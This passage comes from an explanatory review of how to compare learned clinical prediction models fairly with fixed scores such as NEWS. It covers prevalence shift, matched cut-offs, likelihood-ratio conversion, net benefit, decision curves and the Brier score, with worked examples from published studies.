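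The same objection applies to methods that correct for other kinds of change. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* presents a method that adjusts a model's outputs when a new scanner alters the images. This method assumes that prevalence has stayed roughly the same, whereas the log-odds correction assumes that only prevalence has changed. Either method could therefore wrongly adjust for a change that the other was meant to correct, and the paper warns against using its method for automatic recalibration when the cause of the shift is unclear. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses statistical tests to identify whether the cause is a change in prevalence or in the images.

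Investigating causes takes time and expertise, and doctors may have to use the model in the meantime. Swaminathan and colleagues accept this and do not oppose recalibration once the model's failure is at least partly explained. They also point out that local recalibration is often impractical. About 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, and many of these units have fewer than five beds. A unit that small would need years to collect enough sepsis cases to fit even one constant. Knowing that a model fails where doctors sedate patients differently would help every such hospital without any new data.

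## How can a learned model be compared fairly with a fixed score?

The most reliable way to compare a learned model with a fixed score is to test both on the same patients, against the same outcome over the same period. Prevalence and case-mix are then identical, so they can't explain a difference in performance. The patients' data must also not have been used to develop the learned model.

### One set of patients

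The Yale study by Edelson and colleagues meets these conditions. Its patients' data had not been used to develop eCARTv5, and every score was tested on predicting deterioration within the next 24 hours. The Epic Deterioration Index, another learned model, produced values more often than the other scores, and a score with more values has more chances to cross its cut-off. The researchers therefore compared all six scores each time the Epic index produced a value, using the latest value of each of the others.

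eCARTv5 had an AUROC of 0.895 (95% confidence interval 0.891 to 0.900), compared with 0.829 (0.824 to 0.835) for NEWS, a difference far larger than chance would explain. The Epic index had a lower AUROC than NEWS, at 0.808. Edelson and Churpek also helped develop eCARTv5, which is a reason to look for independent comparisons as well.

A comparison on the same patients can still be biased. At four of the seven campuses, nurses received mobile alerts during the study. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents deterioration, the analysis counts that alert as a false alarm, so the score that triggered the alerts may look worse than it is.

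### Testing the difference in pairs

Suppose a learned model finds 80 of 100 ill patients and a fixed score finds 70 of 100. If each were tested on a different group of patients, the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point difference would run from about −2 to 22 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance.

If they were the same 100 patients, the model and the score would usually both miss the hard cases, and much of the chance variation would cancel out. Suppose both find 66 of the patients, both miss 16, the model alone finds 14, and the score alone finds 4. Only the 18 patients found by one but not the other help to show which is better, and the interval narrows to about 2 to 18. The DeLong test, which Edelson and colleagues used, applies the same idea to AUROCs.

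*Predicting Future Organ Support Needs Using Longitudinal Emergency Department Data* compares three learned models with NEWS2 in 1,545 emergency patients, of whom 43 needed organ support or died within 48 hours. NEWS2 missed 14 patients whom at least one model identified, and it identified only 2 whom all three models missed.

This is weaker evidence for the models than it looks, because three models have three chances to find each patient, and each raised more false alarms than NEWS2. The models had a sensitivity of 78–83% and a specificity of 70–71%, compared with 61% and 78% for NEWS2. At this prevalence, those figures imply a precision of about 7% for both the models and NEWS2. A lower NEWS2 cut-off would also have found more patients, so the models may be better or may only have had more sensitive cut-offs.

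### A gain that came from the cut-off

Giving both models the same cut-off can also be unfair. Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, compared two versions of logistic regression, a common method that predicts a probability from a weighted sum of findings. To avoid fitting chance patterns, the standard version pulls the weights towards zero, while the new version pulls them towards values suggested by AI language models. Both are learned models, but the problem that arose in comparing them also affects comparisons with fixed scores.

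One of their datasets covers diabetes in women of the Pima, a Native American people. They trained both versions on 316 women aged 29 or under, with a prevalence of 21.2%, and tested them on 372 older women, with a prevalence of 49.5%. At a cut-off of 0.5, F1 was 0.647 for the new version and 0.558 for the standard one. The gain of 0.089 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.039 to 0.143, based on 2,000 random resamples, with both versions tested on the same women in each.

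Langseth and colleagues then chose a cut-off for each version using only the training data. They tried 91 values and kept the one with the highest average F1 on women set aside from the fitting. The best cut-off was 0.25 for both versions. It raised the standard version's F1 on the older women by 0.166, to 0.724. This increase was nearly twice the gain that the new method had seemed to offer, and the new version no longer had a significant advantage. On a heart disease dataset, where prevalence rose from 45.9% to 53.0%, an apparent gain of 0.048 also stopped being significant when the cut-offs were chosen this way.

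The log-odds correction shows why 0.5 was a poor threshold. If only the prevalence had changed, a prediction of 50% from a model trained at 21.2% prevalence would mean a risk of about 78% at 49.5% prevalence. Both versions therefore left many women with diabetes unflagged. The new version flagged more of them because it tended to give higher probabilities, but it was hardly better at ranking the women, with an AUROC of 0.780 against 0.773.

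Langseth and colleagues recommend tuning the cut-off of every model, including the baseline, and stating the prevalence shift as part of the study's design. They also recommend measures that need no cut-off, such as log loss, which penalises a model more heavily the less probability it gave to what happened. The new version had lower log loss on both datasets, though for diabetes the average improvement could have been due to chance.

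A change in prevalence can still distort a comparison based on log loss. When prevalence has more than doubled, a model whose predictions happen to be higher will usually have a lower log loss, for the same reason that it has a higher F1 at 0.5. A stricter test would correct both models for the new prevalence before comparing them. Log loss also requires predicted risks, so it can't be calculated from raw NEWS points.

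### Matching the operating points

If two scores have equal sensitivity, they detect the same number of ill patients, so the better score is the one with fewer false alarms. If they raise the same number of alerts instead, the one that detects more ill patients must also raise fewer false alarms. Either kind of matching therefore shows which score is better, and in a pure prevalence shift that score keeps its higher precision at every prevalence.

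If the two scores are not matched on sensitivity or false positive rate, one often has the higher sensitivity and the other the lower false positive rate. The better choice then depends on prevalence and on how harmful each kind of mistake is, so the comparison needs a measure that accounts for both, such as net benefit.

Edelson and colleagues chose two eCARTv5 cut-offs to match NEWS. One had the sensitivity closest to that of a NEWS of 5, and the other had the specificity closest to that of a NEWS of 7. They matched the cut-offs on single observations, so the match is only approximate when results are counted per admission. The table scales their results to 1,000 admissions.

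| | Patients flagged | Ill patients found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS of 5 or more | 318 | 39 | 279 |
| eCARTv5 of 94 or more | 204 | 39 | 165 |
| NEWS of 7 or more | 142 | 31 | 111 |
| eCARTv5 of 97 or more | 129 | 35 | 94 |

At the lower pair of cut-offs, eCARTv5 flagged 41,540 fewer patients than NEWS across the whole study and found 66 fewer deteriorations out of 16,693. At the higher pair, it flagged 4,809 fewer patients and found 1,473 more deteriorations.

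An unmatched comparison can make the model's advantage look much larger. eCARTv5 at a cut-off of 97 produces 59% fewer alerts than NEWS at a cut-off of 5, but raising the NEWS cut-off to 7 alone cuts alerts by 55%, though it misses more ill patients. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* notes that any system can reduce its alerts by detecting fewer patients, so it compares its own model for cardiac intensive care with NEWS and an older score, MEWS, at cut-offs that give all three the same sensitivity.

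Moving the learned model's cut-off is usually easier than moving the fixed score's, because NEWS has few possible totals and may have none with a sensitivity of exactly 80%. Staff also already act on a NEWS of 5 or 7. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* takes this approach, comparing alarms at a NEWS2 of 7 and at a score of 11 on SOFA, a scale of organ failure. These cut-offs were chosen because clinicians can interpret them, not for their sensitivity.

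Matching on the test data shows which score is better, but a hospital has to set its cut-off in advance and accept the sensitivity it gets. In their larger study of 21 hospitals, Churpek and colleagues used cut-offs of 93 for eCARTv5 and 5 for NEWS. Sensitivity was similar, at 51.8% for eCARTv5 and 49.7% for NEWS. Precision was 9.0% for eCARTv5 and 5.4% for NEWS, which is about 10 and 18 false alarms for each correct one.

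If matching is impossible, for example because the comparison uses F1, researchers should choose both cut-offs by the same procedure and from the same data. A study that tunes the model's cut-off for F1 but keeps the NEWS cut-off at 5 repeats the mistake in the diabetes example.

### Inputs and the choice of opponent

A fixed score can also do worse than a learned model because researchers usually calculate it afterwards from hospital records, where some inputs are missing. The cardiac arrest study follows the Royal College of Physicians' guidance and adds up whatever NEWS2 inputs are available, so a patient with no recorded breathing rate can score up to 3 points too low. Developers can train a learned model on records with the same gaps. The comparison is fair if hospitals would calculate NEWS2 from those records, but perhaps not if a nurse would calculate it at the bedside.

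The fixed score may also be used outside the setting it was made for. NEWS was designed for wards, and the cardiac intensive care paper accepts that a model may beat it in intensive care partly because the score doesn't suit that setting. The paper argues that the comparison still shows what a unit would gain by replacing the score it uses now. Judging whether the new model is well engineered requires a separate comparison with simpler learned models. A standard tree-based model with the same inputs came close to the paper's full system (0.805 against 0.816).

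### When the scores ran on different patients

Often no study has tested both scores on the same patients, so readers compare figures from separate papers. The two eCARTv5 studies show how misleading this can be. The precision of NEWS in the Yale column is calculated from its published sensitivity and specificity.

| | Yale study | 21-hospital study |
|---|---|---|
| NEWS of 5 or more: sensitivity | 52% | 50% |
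| NEWS of 5 or more: precision | about 10% | 5.4% |
| eCARTv5 at the matching cut-off: sensitivity | about 52% | 52% |
| eCARTv5 at the matching cut-off: precision | 17.3% | 9.0% |
| AUROC of NEWS | 0.829 | 0.766 |
| AUROC of eCARTv5 | 0.895 | 0.834 |

eCARTv5 is well ahead of NEWS in both studies. But comparing NEWS's results from the Yale study with eCARTv5's from the other would show equal sensitivity, almost equal AUROCs and slightly higher precision for NEWS. The two studies may even share patients, since both include hospitals in Connecticut. One clear difference is that Edelson and colleagues calculated the AUROC from one random observation per admission, whereas Churpek and colleagues used all 133 million observations, so patients with long stays counted many times.

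Differences in prevalence, at least, can be corrected for. Suppose a learned model has 80% sensitivity and 60% precision in one paper, where prevalence is 30%, and a fixed score has 80% sensitivity and 25% precision in another, where prevalence is 5%. The model's precision is more than twice as high, but without a correction for prevalence, this is little evidence that the model is better.

### Recovering the operating point

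Sensitivity, precision and prevalence together determine the false positive rate. The simplest way to find it is to fill in the two-by-two table for 1,000 patients.

| | Learned model | Fixed score |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 300 | 50 |
| True positives | 0.8 × 300 = 240 | 0.8 × 50 = 40 |
| Patients flagged | 240 / 0.60 = 400 | 40 / 0.25 = 160 |
| False positives | 160 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 160 / 700 = 22.9% | 120 / 950 = 12.6% |
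| Positive likelihood ratio | 3.5 | 6.3 |

The fixed score is better because it finds the same share of ill patients and wrongly flags about half as large a share of well ones.

The likelihood ratios are enough to rank the scores only because the sensitivities are equal. A stricter cut-off usually has a higher ratio, as it did for NEWS at Yale. Ranking scores by this ratio alone would therefore favour the score whose paper used the stricter cut-off.

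If the sensitivities differ, the papers' ROC curves may show each score's false positive rate at a shared sensitivity. If a paper gives only one point, it supports only a rough upper bound on the false positive rate at another sensitivity. Suppose the model had a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%. Ignoring one alert in nine at random would lower these to 80% and 26.7%, so the model can achieve 80% sensitivity with a false positive rate of 26.7% or less. Raising the cut-off would normally give a lower rate, but one point isn't enough to calculate how much lower.

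Papers that omit sensitivity or specificity sometimes give enough to work it out:

- From F1 and precision: sensitivity = F1 × precision / (2 × precision − F1).
- From accuracy, sensitivity and prevalence: specificity = (accuracy − prevalence × sensitivity) / (1 − prevalence).

Rounding can make these calculations very imprecise. A specificity reported as 99% could be between 98.5% and 99.5%, so the false positive rate could be between 0.5% and 1.5%. With a sensitivity of 80%, the likelihood ratio would then lie between 53 and 160. Using the original patient counts is safer when a paper gives them.

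### Converting to a reference prevalence

Bayes' rule gives the precision of the model and the fixed score at any shared prevalence. At 5%, the odds of disease are 0.053. Multiplying them by the model's likelihood ratio of 3.5 gives odds of 0.184, or a precision of 16%. The score's likelihood ratio of 6.3 gives a precision of 25%. At 30%, the odds of disease are 0.429, and the same calculation gives a precision of 60% for the model and 73% for the score.

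Repeating the calculation over the range that clinics are likely to have shows how much the difference matters in each.

| Prevalence | 1% | 5% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the learned model | 3.4% | 16% | 28% | 60% | 78% |
| Precision of the fixed score | 6.0% | 25% | 41% | 73% | 86% |
| False alarms per correct alert, learned model | 28 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
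| False alarms per correct alert, fixed score | 16 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

The model raises 1.8 times as many false alarms as the score at any prevalence. At 1% prevalence, that means 12 or 13 extra false alarms for every patient found, and at 50%, about one extra for every eight patients found.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

The recovered likelihood ratios are estimates, and the converted precision inherits their uncertainty. The usual approximation for the standard error works on the logarithm of the ratio:

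standard error = √(1/TP − 1/ill + 1/FP − 1/well)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and "ill" and "well" are the numbers of patients in each group. If each paper studied 1,000 patients, the standard error is 0.075 for the model and 0.111 for the score. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, then converting back from logarithms, gives these ranges:

| | Likelihood ratio (95% interval) | Precision at 5% prevalence |
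|---|---|---|
| Learned model | 3.0 to 4.1 | 14% to 18% |
| Fixed score | 5.1 to 7.9 | 21% to 29% |

The two studies included different patients, so their results can't be paired, and the errors of both contribute to the comparison. The standard error of the difference between the logarithms of the ratios is √(0.075² + 0.111²), or 0.134. The score's ratio is 1.8 times the model's, with an interval of 1.4 to 2.4. With only 100 patients in each study, the interval would be 0.8 to 4.2, and the score's higher ratio could be due to chance.

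The sensitivities are also uncertain. If a score identifies 40 of 50 ill patients, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 67% to 89%, so two scores with a measured sensitivity of 80% may not be matched in true sensitivity.

The uncertainty is greatest when the result for a very specific score is based on few false positives, as one team's was in RARE25. In an example from Brabec and colleagues, a false positive rate of 0.1% is based on ten false positives. If the true rate could be 50% higher or lower, and the sensitivity is within 10% of its measured value, the range of possible values for the converted precision is widest at a prevalence of about 0.15%, where it spans 31 percentage points.

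They also tested their advice to convert precision instead of resampling the data. They used an image-recognition network to find one kind of lizard that appears in 0.1% of a set of ImageNet photographs. They then estimated precision at a prevalence of 1% in two ways, by applying the formula to the full set and by randomly dropping about nine in ten of the images without that lizard. Across 30 repetitions, the precision-recall curves from the reduced sets varied considerably, although each set had 5,000 images.

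### Rescaling false alarms between two intensive care databases

Hyland, Faltys and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure*, applied such a conversion to real patients. Their learned model predicts every five minutes whether a patient's circulation will fail within eight hours. They defined failure as raised blood lactate together with either low blood pressure or the use of drugs to support the circulation. They developed the model on HiRID, a database from the intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, then tested a simpler version with 17 variables on 9,040 patients in MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital.

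Positive time points made up 3.1% of the Bern data and 1.8% of the Boston data. To compare the two precision-recall curves, Hyland and colleagues multiplied the number of false alarms in Boston by this factor:

s = (1 / prevalence in Bern − 1) / (1 / prevalence in Boston − 1)

There are 1 / prevalence − 1 negative time points for each positive one, which is 31.3 in Bern and 54.6 in Boston. With a fixed false positive rate, the number of false alarms is proportional to the number of negative time points. If Boston had only 31.3 negatives per positive, it would therefore have 31.3 / 54.6 = 0.57 times as many false alarms for the same number of correct alarms. Siblini and colleagues make the same correction with their factor k, which adjusts precision to a reference prevalence.

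Suppose the model flagged 100 positive and 233 negative time points in Boston, a precision of 30%. Multiplying the 233 by 0.57 gives about 134, which raises precision to 43%. This estimates the model's precision in Boston if prevalence there matched Bern's. Doctors in Boston would still see 30%, so the uncorrected curves, which Hyland and colleagues also published, matter too.

Alarms were harder to convert than time points. After each alarm, the system stays silent for 30 minutes, so the number of alarms is no longer proportional to the number of time points above the cut-off. On each database, Hyland and colleagues ran a system that made random predictions under the same silencing rule, and they used the area under its precision-recall curve as the prevalence in the formula for s. This is a sensible estimate of what chance would achieve, but the derivation is no longer exact because sensitivity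 is calculated over episodes of circulatory failure and precision over alarms, and one episode can have several alarms before it.

After the correction, the Boston results were only slightly worse than those from Bern. The remaining gap is hard to interpret because the databases also differ in ways that no correction factor can fix. The Bern monitors recorded blood pressure every two minutes, while the Boston data contain about one value an hour, so the researchers had to fill in most of the five-minute steps. The Boston records also lacked three of the 20 most important variables, so the simpler version has only 17. The sparse readings may also have affected the prevalence of 1.8%, since a short episode of low blood pressure can fall between two hourly values.

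### What conversion cannot repair

Conversion to a reference prevalence corrects only the ratio of ill to well patients, so the spectrum effect can still distort the comparison.

The invented example is vulnerable to this problem because the learned model was tested at a prevalence of 30% and the fixed score at 5%. In the analysis of 6,909 diagnostic studies described earlier, a test with a likelihood ratio of 4.0 in the lowest-prevalence studies would have had a ratio of about 2.5 in the highest-prevalence studies, a difference of a factor of 1.6. The score's lead over the model is a factor of 1.8, so most of it could come from easier patients. Dividing the lead by 1.6 leaves 1.1, with an interval of about 0.9 to 1.5, so the comparison no longer shows that either is better. The factor of 1.6 is an average across many tests, so it can't serve as a correction, but it is a useful check on whether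 a lead is large enough to trust.

Case-mix reweighting could make the two groups more alike, but it needs the individual records, which published summaries do not include.

Studies also differ in what they measured. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that to test a model properly, a dataset must represent the patients on whom doctors will use it. The outcome and the inputs must be defined and measured as they are in practice, and every input must be available when the prediction is due. For example, a model used before an operation to predict death afterwards cannot use anything recorded during the operation.

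These requirements are especially important when the comparison spans two datasets. If one paper defines sepsis strictly and another loosely, the two scores are tested on different tasks, and changing the prevalence does not remove that difference. The same is true if one paper uses each patient's highest score over a whole stay and the other evaluates every hour separately, or if one predicts sepsis 4 hours ahead and the other 48.

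### When no comparison is possible

Sometimes the right conclusion is that the published figures cannot rank the two scores. This is the case if:

- a paper does not give enough to recover the operating point, for example only an accuracy and a prevalence;
- one score has the higher sensitivity and the other the lower false positive rate, and there are no curves to match them on;
- the outcomes, time windows or units of counting differ;
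- the lead is no larger than a change in case-mix could plausibly produce.

Comparing AUROCs avoids the need to match cut-offs, but the eCARTv5 studies show that AUROCs can differ between studies for reasons other than prevalence. Both scores' AUROCs were more than 0.06 lower in one study than in the other, a drop about as large as the difference between the two scores.

The model's lead over NEWS was much steadier, at 0.066 in one study and 0.068 in the other. In the three health systems of the larger study, the AUROC of NEWS ranged from 0.744 to 0.808, while eCARTv5's lead ranged from 0.063 to 0.086. This suggests that if two learned models were each tested against NEWS, but on different patients, their leads over NEWS are a better basis for comparing them than their AUROCs. The comparison is still indirect, and a lead can shrink where NEWS works unusually well for the patients.

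A better solution is to compare the learned model and the fixed score on the same patients. Researchers who have the learned model's test data can usually do this, because the rules of a fixed score such as NEWS are public and they can calculate it if the records contain its inputs. Running a learned model on a fixed score's test data is harder, because many learned models are proprietary and need dozens of inputs.

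When no established score fits the task, researchers can build a simple baseline. Hyland and colleagues found published models for related problems, with AUROCs of 0.92 for predicting the need for drugs that raise blood pressure, 0.95 for low blood pressure 15 minutes ahead and 0.83 for septic shock. None predicted circulatory failure as they defined it, so they did not compare their model with these figures. Instead, they fitted a small decision tree, much like a conventional alarm, to the latest values of the three variables in their definition and ran it on the same patients. The tree's AUROC was 0.883, compared with 0.940 for their full model.

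## Which measures show whether a score is worth using at a clinic's own prevalence?

In the previous section's invented example, the fixed score was better than the learned model, but a clinic might do even better by treating everyone or no one, depending on how common the disease is and how much harm a false alarm does. Net benefit combines these two factors with a score's sensitivity and false positive rate.

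### Deriving net benefit

"Treatment" here means whatever follows a positive result, such as a drug, a biopsy or an urgent visit from a doctor. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, start from the good that treatment does an ill patient, P, and the harm it does a well one, L. For a patient with risk p, the expected good is p × P and the expected harm is (1 − p) × L. Treatment becomes worthwhile at the risk t where the two are equal:

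t / (1 − t) = L / P

If t is 10%, L / P is 1/9. A false alarm then does a ninth as much harm as a correct alarm does good, so up to nine false alarms are acceptable for each correct one.

The value of t is a medical judgement, and doctors disagree about it. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help surgeons choose between conservative and more extensive surgery. Clinicians from different countries proposed values of t from 5% to 40%. Choosing 5% means accepting 19 unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one, while choosing 40% means accepting three unnecessary operations for every two necessary ones.

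The share of all patients who are ill and flagged is sensitivity × prevalence, and the share who are well and flagged is false positive rate × (1 − prevalence). Net benefit counts each true positive as 1 and subtracts t / (1 − t) for each false positive:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − false positive rate × (1 − prevalence) × t / (1 − t)

*Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) compares the net benefit from this formula with that of two strategies that need no score. Treating no one has a net benefit of 0. Treating everyone makes the sensitivity and false positive rate both 100%, so its net benefit is prevalence − (1 − prevalence) × t / (1 − t).

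### The learned model and the fixed score at t = 10%

Both scores have a sensitivity of 80%, but the false positive rate is 22.9% for the learned model and 12.6% for the fixed score. At 5% prevalence, the learned model's net benefit is 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.229 × 0.95 / 9, or 0.016. The table repeats the calculation at other prevalences, assuming a pure prevalence shift and unchanged cut-offs.

| Prevalence | 1% | 5% | 30% | 50% |
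|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model | −0.017 | 0.016 | 0.222 | 0.387 |
| Fixed score | −0.006 | 0.027 | 0.230 | 0.393 |
| Treat everyone | −0.100 | −0.056 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A net benefit of 0.027 is equivalent to finding 27 ill patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. At 5% prevalence, the fixed score's lead of 0.011 comes from raising 97 fewer false alarms per 1,000 patients. At t = 10%, that reduction is equivalent to finding about 11 more ill patients per 1,000.

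At 30% prevalence, the learned model is no better than treating everyone if the harm of nine false alarms equals the benefit of one correct alarm. The model leaves 600 of 1,000 patients unflagged, and 60 of those are ill. Treating all 600 would help the 60 but needlessly treat the other 540, so the added benefit and harm would cancel.

*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) proves the general rule that a score is better than treating no one if its precision is above the threshold t, and better than treating everyone if the share of unflagged patients who are ill is below t. At 30% prevalence, that share is exactly 10% for the learned model and 8.9% for the fixed score, so the fixed score still has a small advantage over treating everyone.

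The rule also gives the range of prevalences in which each score is worth using, which at t = 10% is 3.1% to 30% for the learned model and 1.7% to 33% for the fixed score. Below its range, a score flags too many patients who are well, and above it, too many of the patients it leaves unflagged are ill.

Net benefit rises with prevalence even where a score is useless. Both scores have their highest net benefit at 50% prevalence, where a clinic should use neither. The maximum possible net benefit equals the prevalence, so some researchers divide by prevalence to get a "standardised" net benefit with a maximum of 1. Van Calster and colleagues report that decision scientists object to this because prevalence is part of what makes a score useful. The division also doesn't remove the effect of prevalence. The fixed score's standardised net benefit is 0.53 at 5% prevalence and 0.77 at 30%.

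### Moving the cut-off, and other costs

The learned model might still be useful at 30% prevalence with a lower cut-off. Its 600 unflagged patients have an average risk of 10%, so unless they all have the same risk, some are above 10% and worth treating. If the clinic corrects the predicted risks for its own prevalence and flags everyone above t, a well-calibrated model should on average do at least as well as treating everyone or no one.

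Researchers often choose the cut-off that maximises sensitivity plus specificity. This treats the two as equally important, which implies that t, the risk above which a doctor would treat, equals the prevalence. Rousson and Zumbrunn tried this method with a model of death from coronary heart disease, fitted to 4,658 people of whom 30% died of it within 30 years. The chosen cut-off was a risk of 30.6%, close to the prevalence. Using the model at this cut-off was worse than treating everyone when a doctor's t was much lower, and worse than treating no one when it was much higher.

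Using a score can also impose a burden that reduces its net benefit. *Decision Curve Analysis*, a software guide, describes a clinician who would not measure a blood marker in more than 30 patients to find one cancer, even if the marker were perfect. The guide therefore subtracts 1/30, or 0.033, from the net benefit of measuring the marker in everyone. A deduction that large would more than cancel the fixed score's net benefit of 0.027 at 5% prevalence. The deduction for NEWS is much smaller than this when nurses already record its inputs.

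Small differences in net benefit can also be due to chance. In a study of 1,000 patients at 30% prevalence, the fixed score's advantage of 0.008 over treating everyone would have a standard error of about 0.008. Hoessly recommends showing such uncertainty, for example with confidence bands. Van Calster and colleagues advise reporting confidence intervals but make an exception for net benefit, because statisticians disagree about whether the intervals help with a decision. Sadatsafavi and colleagues prefer to assess how likely a study of a given size is to identify the best strategy.

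### Decision curves

A decision curve plots net benefit against t, so readers can find the net benefit at their own value of t. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, date the method to 2006 and suggest reading the vertical axis as "benefit" and the horizontal axis as "preference". The net benefit of treating everyone equals the prevalence when t is 0 and falls to zero when t equals the prevalence.

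The Yale counts from the previous section give three points on such a curve for NEWS and eCARTv5. The figures are net benefit per 1,000 admissions at a prevalence of 4.6%.

| | t = 5% | t = 10% | t = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS of 5 or more | 24 | 8 | −10 |
| NEWS of 7 or more | 25 | 19 | 11 |
| eCARTv5 of 94 or more | 30 | 21 | 10 |
| eCARTv5 of 97 or more | 30 | 25 | 18 |
| Flag everyone | −4 | −60 | −122 |

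A hospital that accepts 19 unnecessary reviews for each deterioration found (t = 5%) gets nearly the same value from either NEWS cut-off. At t = 15%, acting on a NEWS of 5 is worse than having no score, because its precision (12%) is below t. eCARTv5 at 97 is about as good as the other options, or better, in every column. These figures overstate the benefit in all four rows because they count every alert as an equally good chance to help, when some come too late to change anything.

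Prevalence can affect a decision curve more than the choice of model does. *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (2026) compares four models for predicting childhood anaemia in several countries. The four curves largely overlapped within each country but differed between countries. Net benefit stayed positive over a wide range of the threshold t in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Mali and Gambia, where anaemia is common, and fell to zero at lower values of t in Jordan and Armenia. But where anaemia is common, a positive net benefit is weak evidence for a model, because treating every child also has a positive net benefit whenever t is below the prevalence. The useful figure is the difference between the model's net benefit and that of treating every child.

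### Case-control data

A net benefit calculated directly from case-control data does not apply to a real clinic, because the researchers chose the ratio of ill to well patients. Suppose a study has 100 ill and 100 well patients. A model fitted at that 50% prevalence assigns a risk of 80% to 80 of the ill patients and 20 of the well ones, and 20% to everyone else. At a threshold of t = 10%, it flags all 200 patients, which gives an apparent net benefit of 0.444.

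If the clinic's prevalence is 5%, the calculation has two steps:

1. Correct the predicted risks with the log-odds formula. The 80% becomes 17.4% and the 20% becomes 1.3%, so the model now flags only the higher group.
2. Weight each patient by the ratio of the clinic's prevalence to the study's. Each ill patient counts as 0.05 / 0.5, or 0.1, and each well patient as 0.95 / 0.5, or 1.9.

The 80 true positives then count as 8 and the 20 false positives as 38, out of a total weight of 200, so net benefit is (8 − 38 / 9) / 200, or 0.019. Rousson and Zumbrunn's method, which puts the sensitivity (80%), false positive rate (20%) and prevalence (5%) into the formula, gives the same answer. Without the first step, the model would flag everyone at the clinic too, and its net benefit would be −0.056.

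The clinic's prevalence has to come from outside the study. If that prevalence is uncertain, Rousson and Zumbrunn suggest drawing decision curves for several plausible prevalences, or fixing t and plotting net benefit against prevalence. The result again assumes a pure shift.

### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and log loss measure how close predicted risks are to actual outcomes, without using t. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which is 1 for ill patients and 0 for well ones. Log loss is the average of −ln(the predicted probability of the actual outcome). Lower values are better for both.

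Both also change with prevalence. A model that gives every patient the same risk, equal to the prevalence, has a Brier score of prevalence × (1 − prevalence). The table compares this useless model with the model from the case-control example, whose risks have been correctly adjusted for each prevalence.

| | 50% prevalence | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, useless model | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.0099 |
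| Brier score, corrected model | 0.160 | 0.075 | 0.0097 |
| Log loss, useless model | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.056 |
| Log loss, corrected model | 0.500 | 0.252 | 0.048 |

The useless model at 10% prevalence has a better Brier score and log loss than the good model at 50%, so comparing either measure between two papers with different prevalences doesn't show which model is better. The scaled Brier score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the useless model's, also changes with prevalence. For the good model, it falls from 0.36 at 50% prevalence to 0.17 at 10% and 0.02 at 1%.

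*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) shows that the Brier score can depend much more on the patients' true risk than on the model's errors. If every patient has a true risk of 10% and the model predicts 20%, the expected score is 0.01 higher than if the model had correctly predicted 10%. If the true risk is 20% and the model predicts it exactly, the expected score is 0.07 higher than for a correct prediction at 10%.

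Both measures can fairly compare two models on the same set of patients. A hospital with case-control data can calculate them for its own prevalence by correcting the risks and applying the same weights as for net benefit. Neither measure accounts for how much harm a false alarm does at that hospital.

### Four essential measures

Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures and recommend that every study report four things:

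- the AUROC, for discrimination;
- a calibration plot;
- a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit with a decision curve;
- a plot of predicted risks, drawn separately for patients with and without the outcome.

Comparing the last of these plots between two hospitals, before correcting the risks, also helps show whether a prevalence shift could be pure.

Van Calster and colleagues judged the 32 measures by two criteria. A measure should be "proper", meaning that a model with wrong risks can't be expected to score better than one with the correct risks. It should also either describe statistical performance alone or correctly account for the harms of mistakes. According to the published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), 17 measures meet both criteria, 14 meet one, and only F1 meets neither.

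Accuracy fails the first criterion unless t is 50%. Suppose 100 patients each have a true risk of 20%, and treatment is worthwhile at a risk of 10% or more. A correct model flags all of them and has an accuracy of 20%, while a model that wrongly gives them a risk of 5% flags none and has an accuracy of 80%. The correct model has the higher net benefit, 0.111 compared with 0.

F1 shares this fault and also ignores true negatives, so its value depends on which outcome the researchers call positive. The test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity had an F1 of 0.32 at 5% prevalence. The same counts would give 0.89 if being well were called positive instead.

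In 894 women, 49% of whom had a malignant tumour, the ADNEX model underestimated risk, and 23% more tumours were malignant than it predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated the model on these women, the Brier score and log loss improved, but accuracy and F1 at a 10% risk threshold became markedly worse. Recalibration put more women above the threshold, which raised sensitivity and lowered specificity. A researcher choosing between the two versions by accuracy would have kept the one that underestimated risk.

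ADNEX also shows why a high net benefit should be compared with that of treating everyone. Before recalibration, the model's net benefit was 0.44 at t = 10%, but extensive surgery for every woman would have had a net benefit of 0.43.

### Averaging over plausible prevalences

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, are more critical of the AUROC, objecting that it ignores calibration. They also prove that, for a calibrated model, the AUROC can be read as accuracy averaged over many prevalences. The model's scores determine the weight given to each prevalence, so the AUROCs of two models weight prevalences differently, and neither weighting necessarily reflects the prevalence at any clinic.

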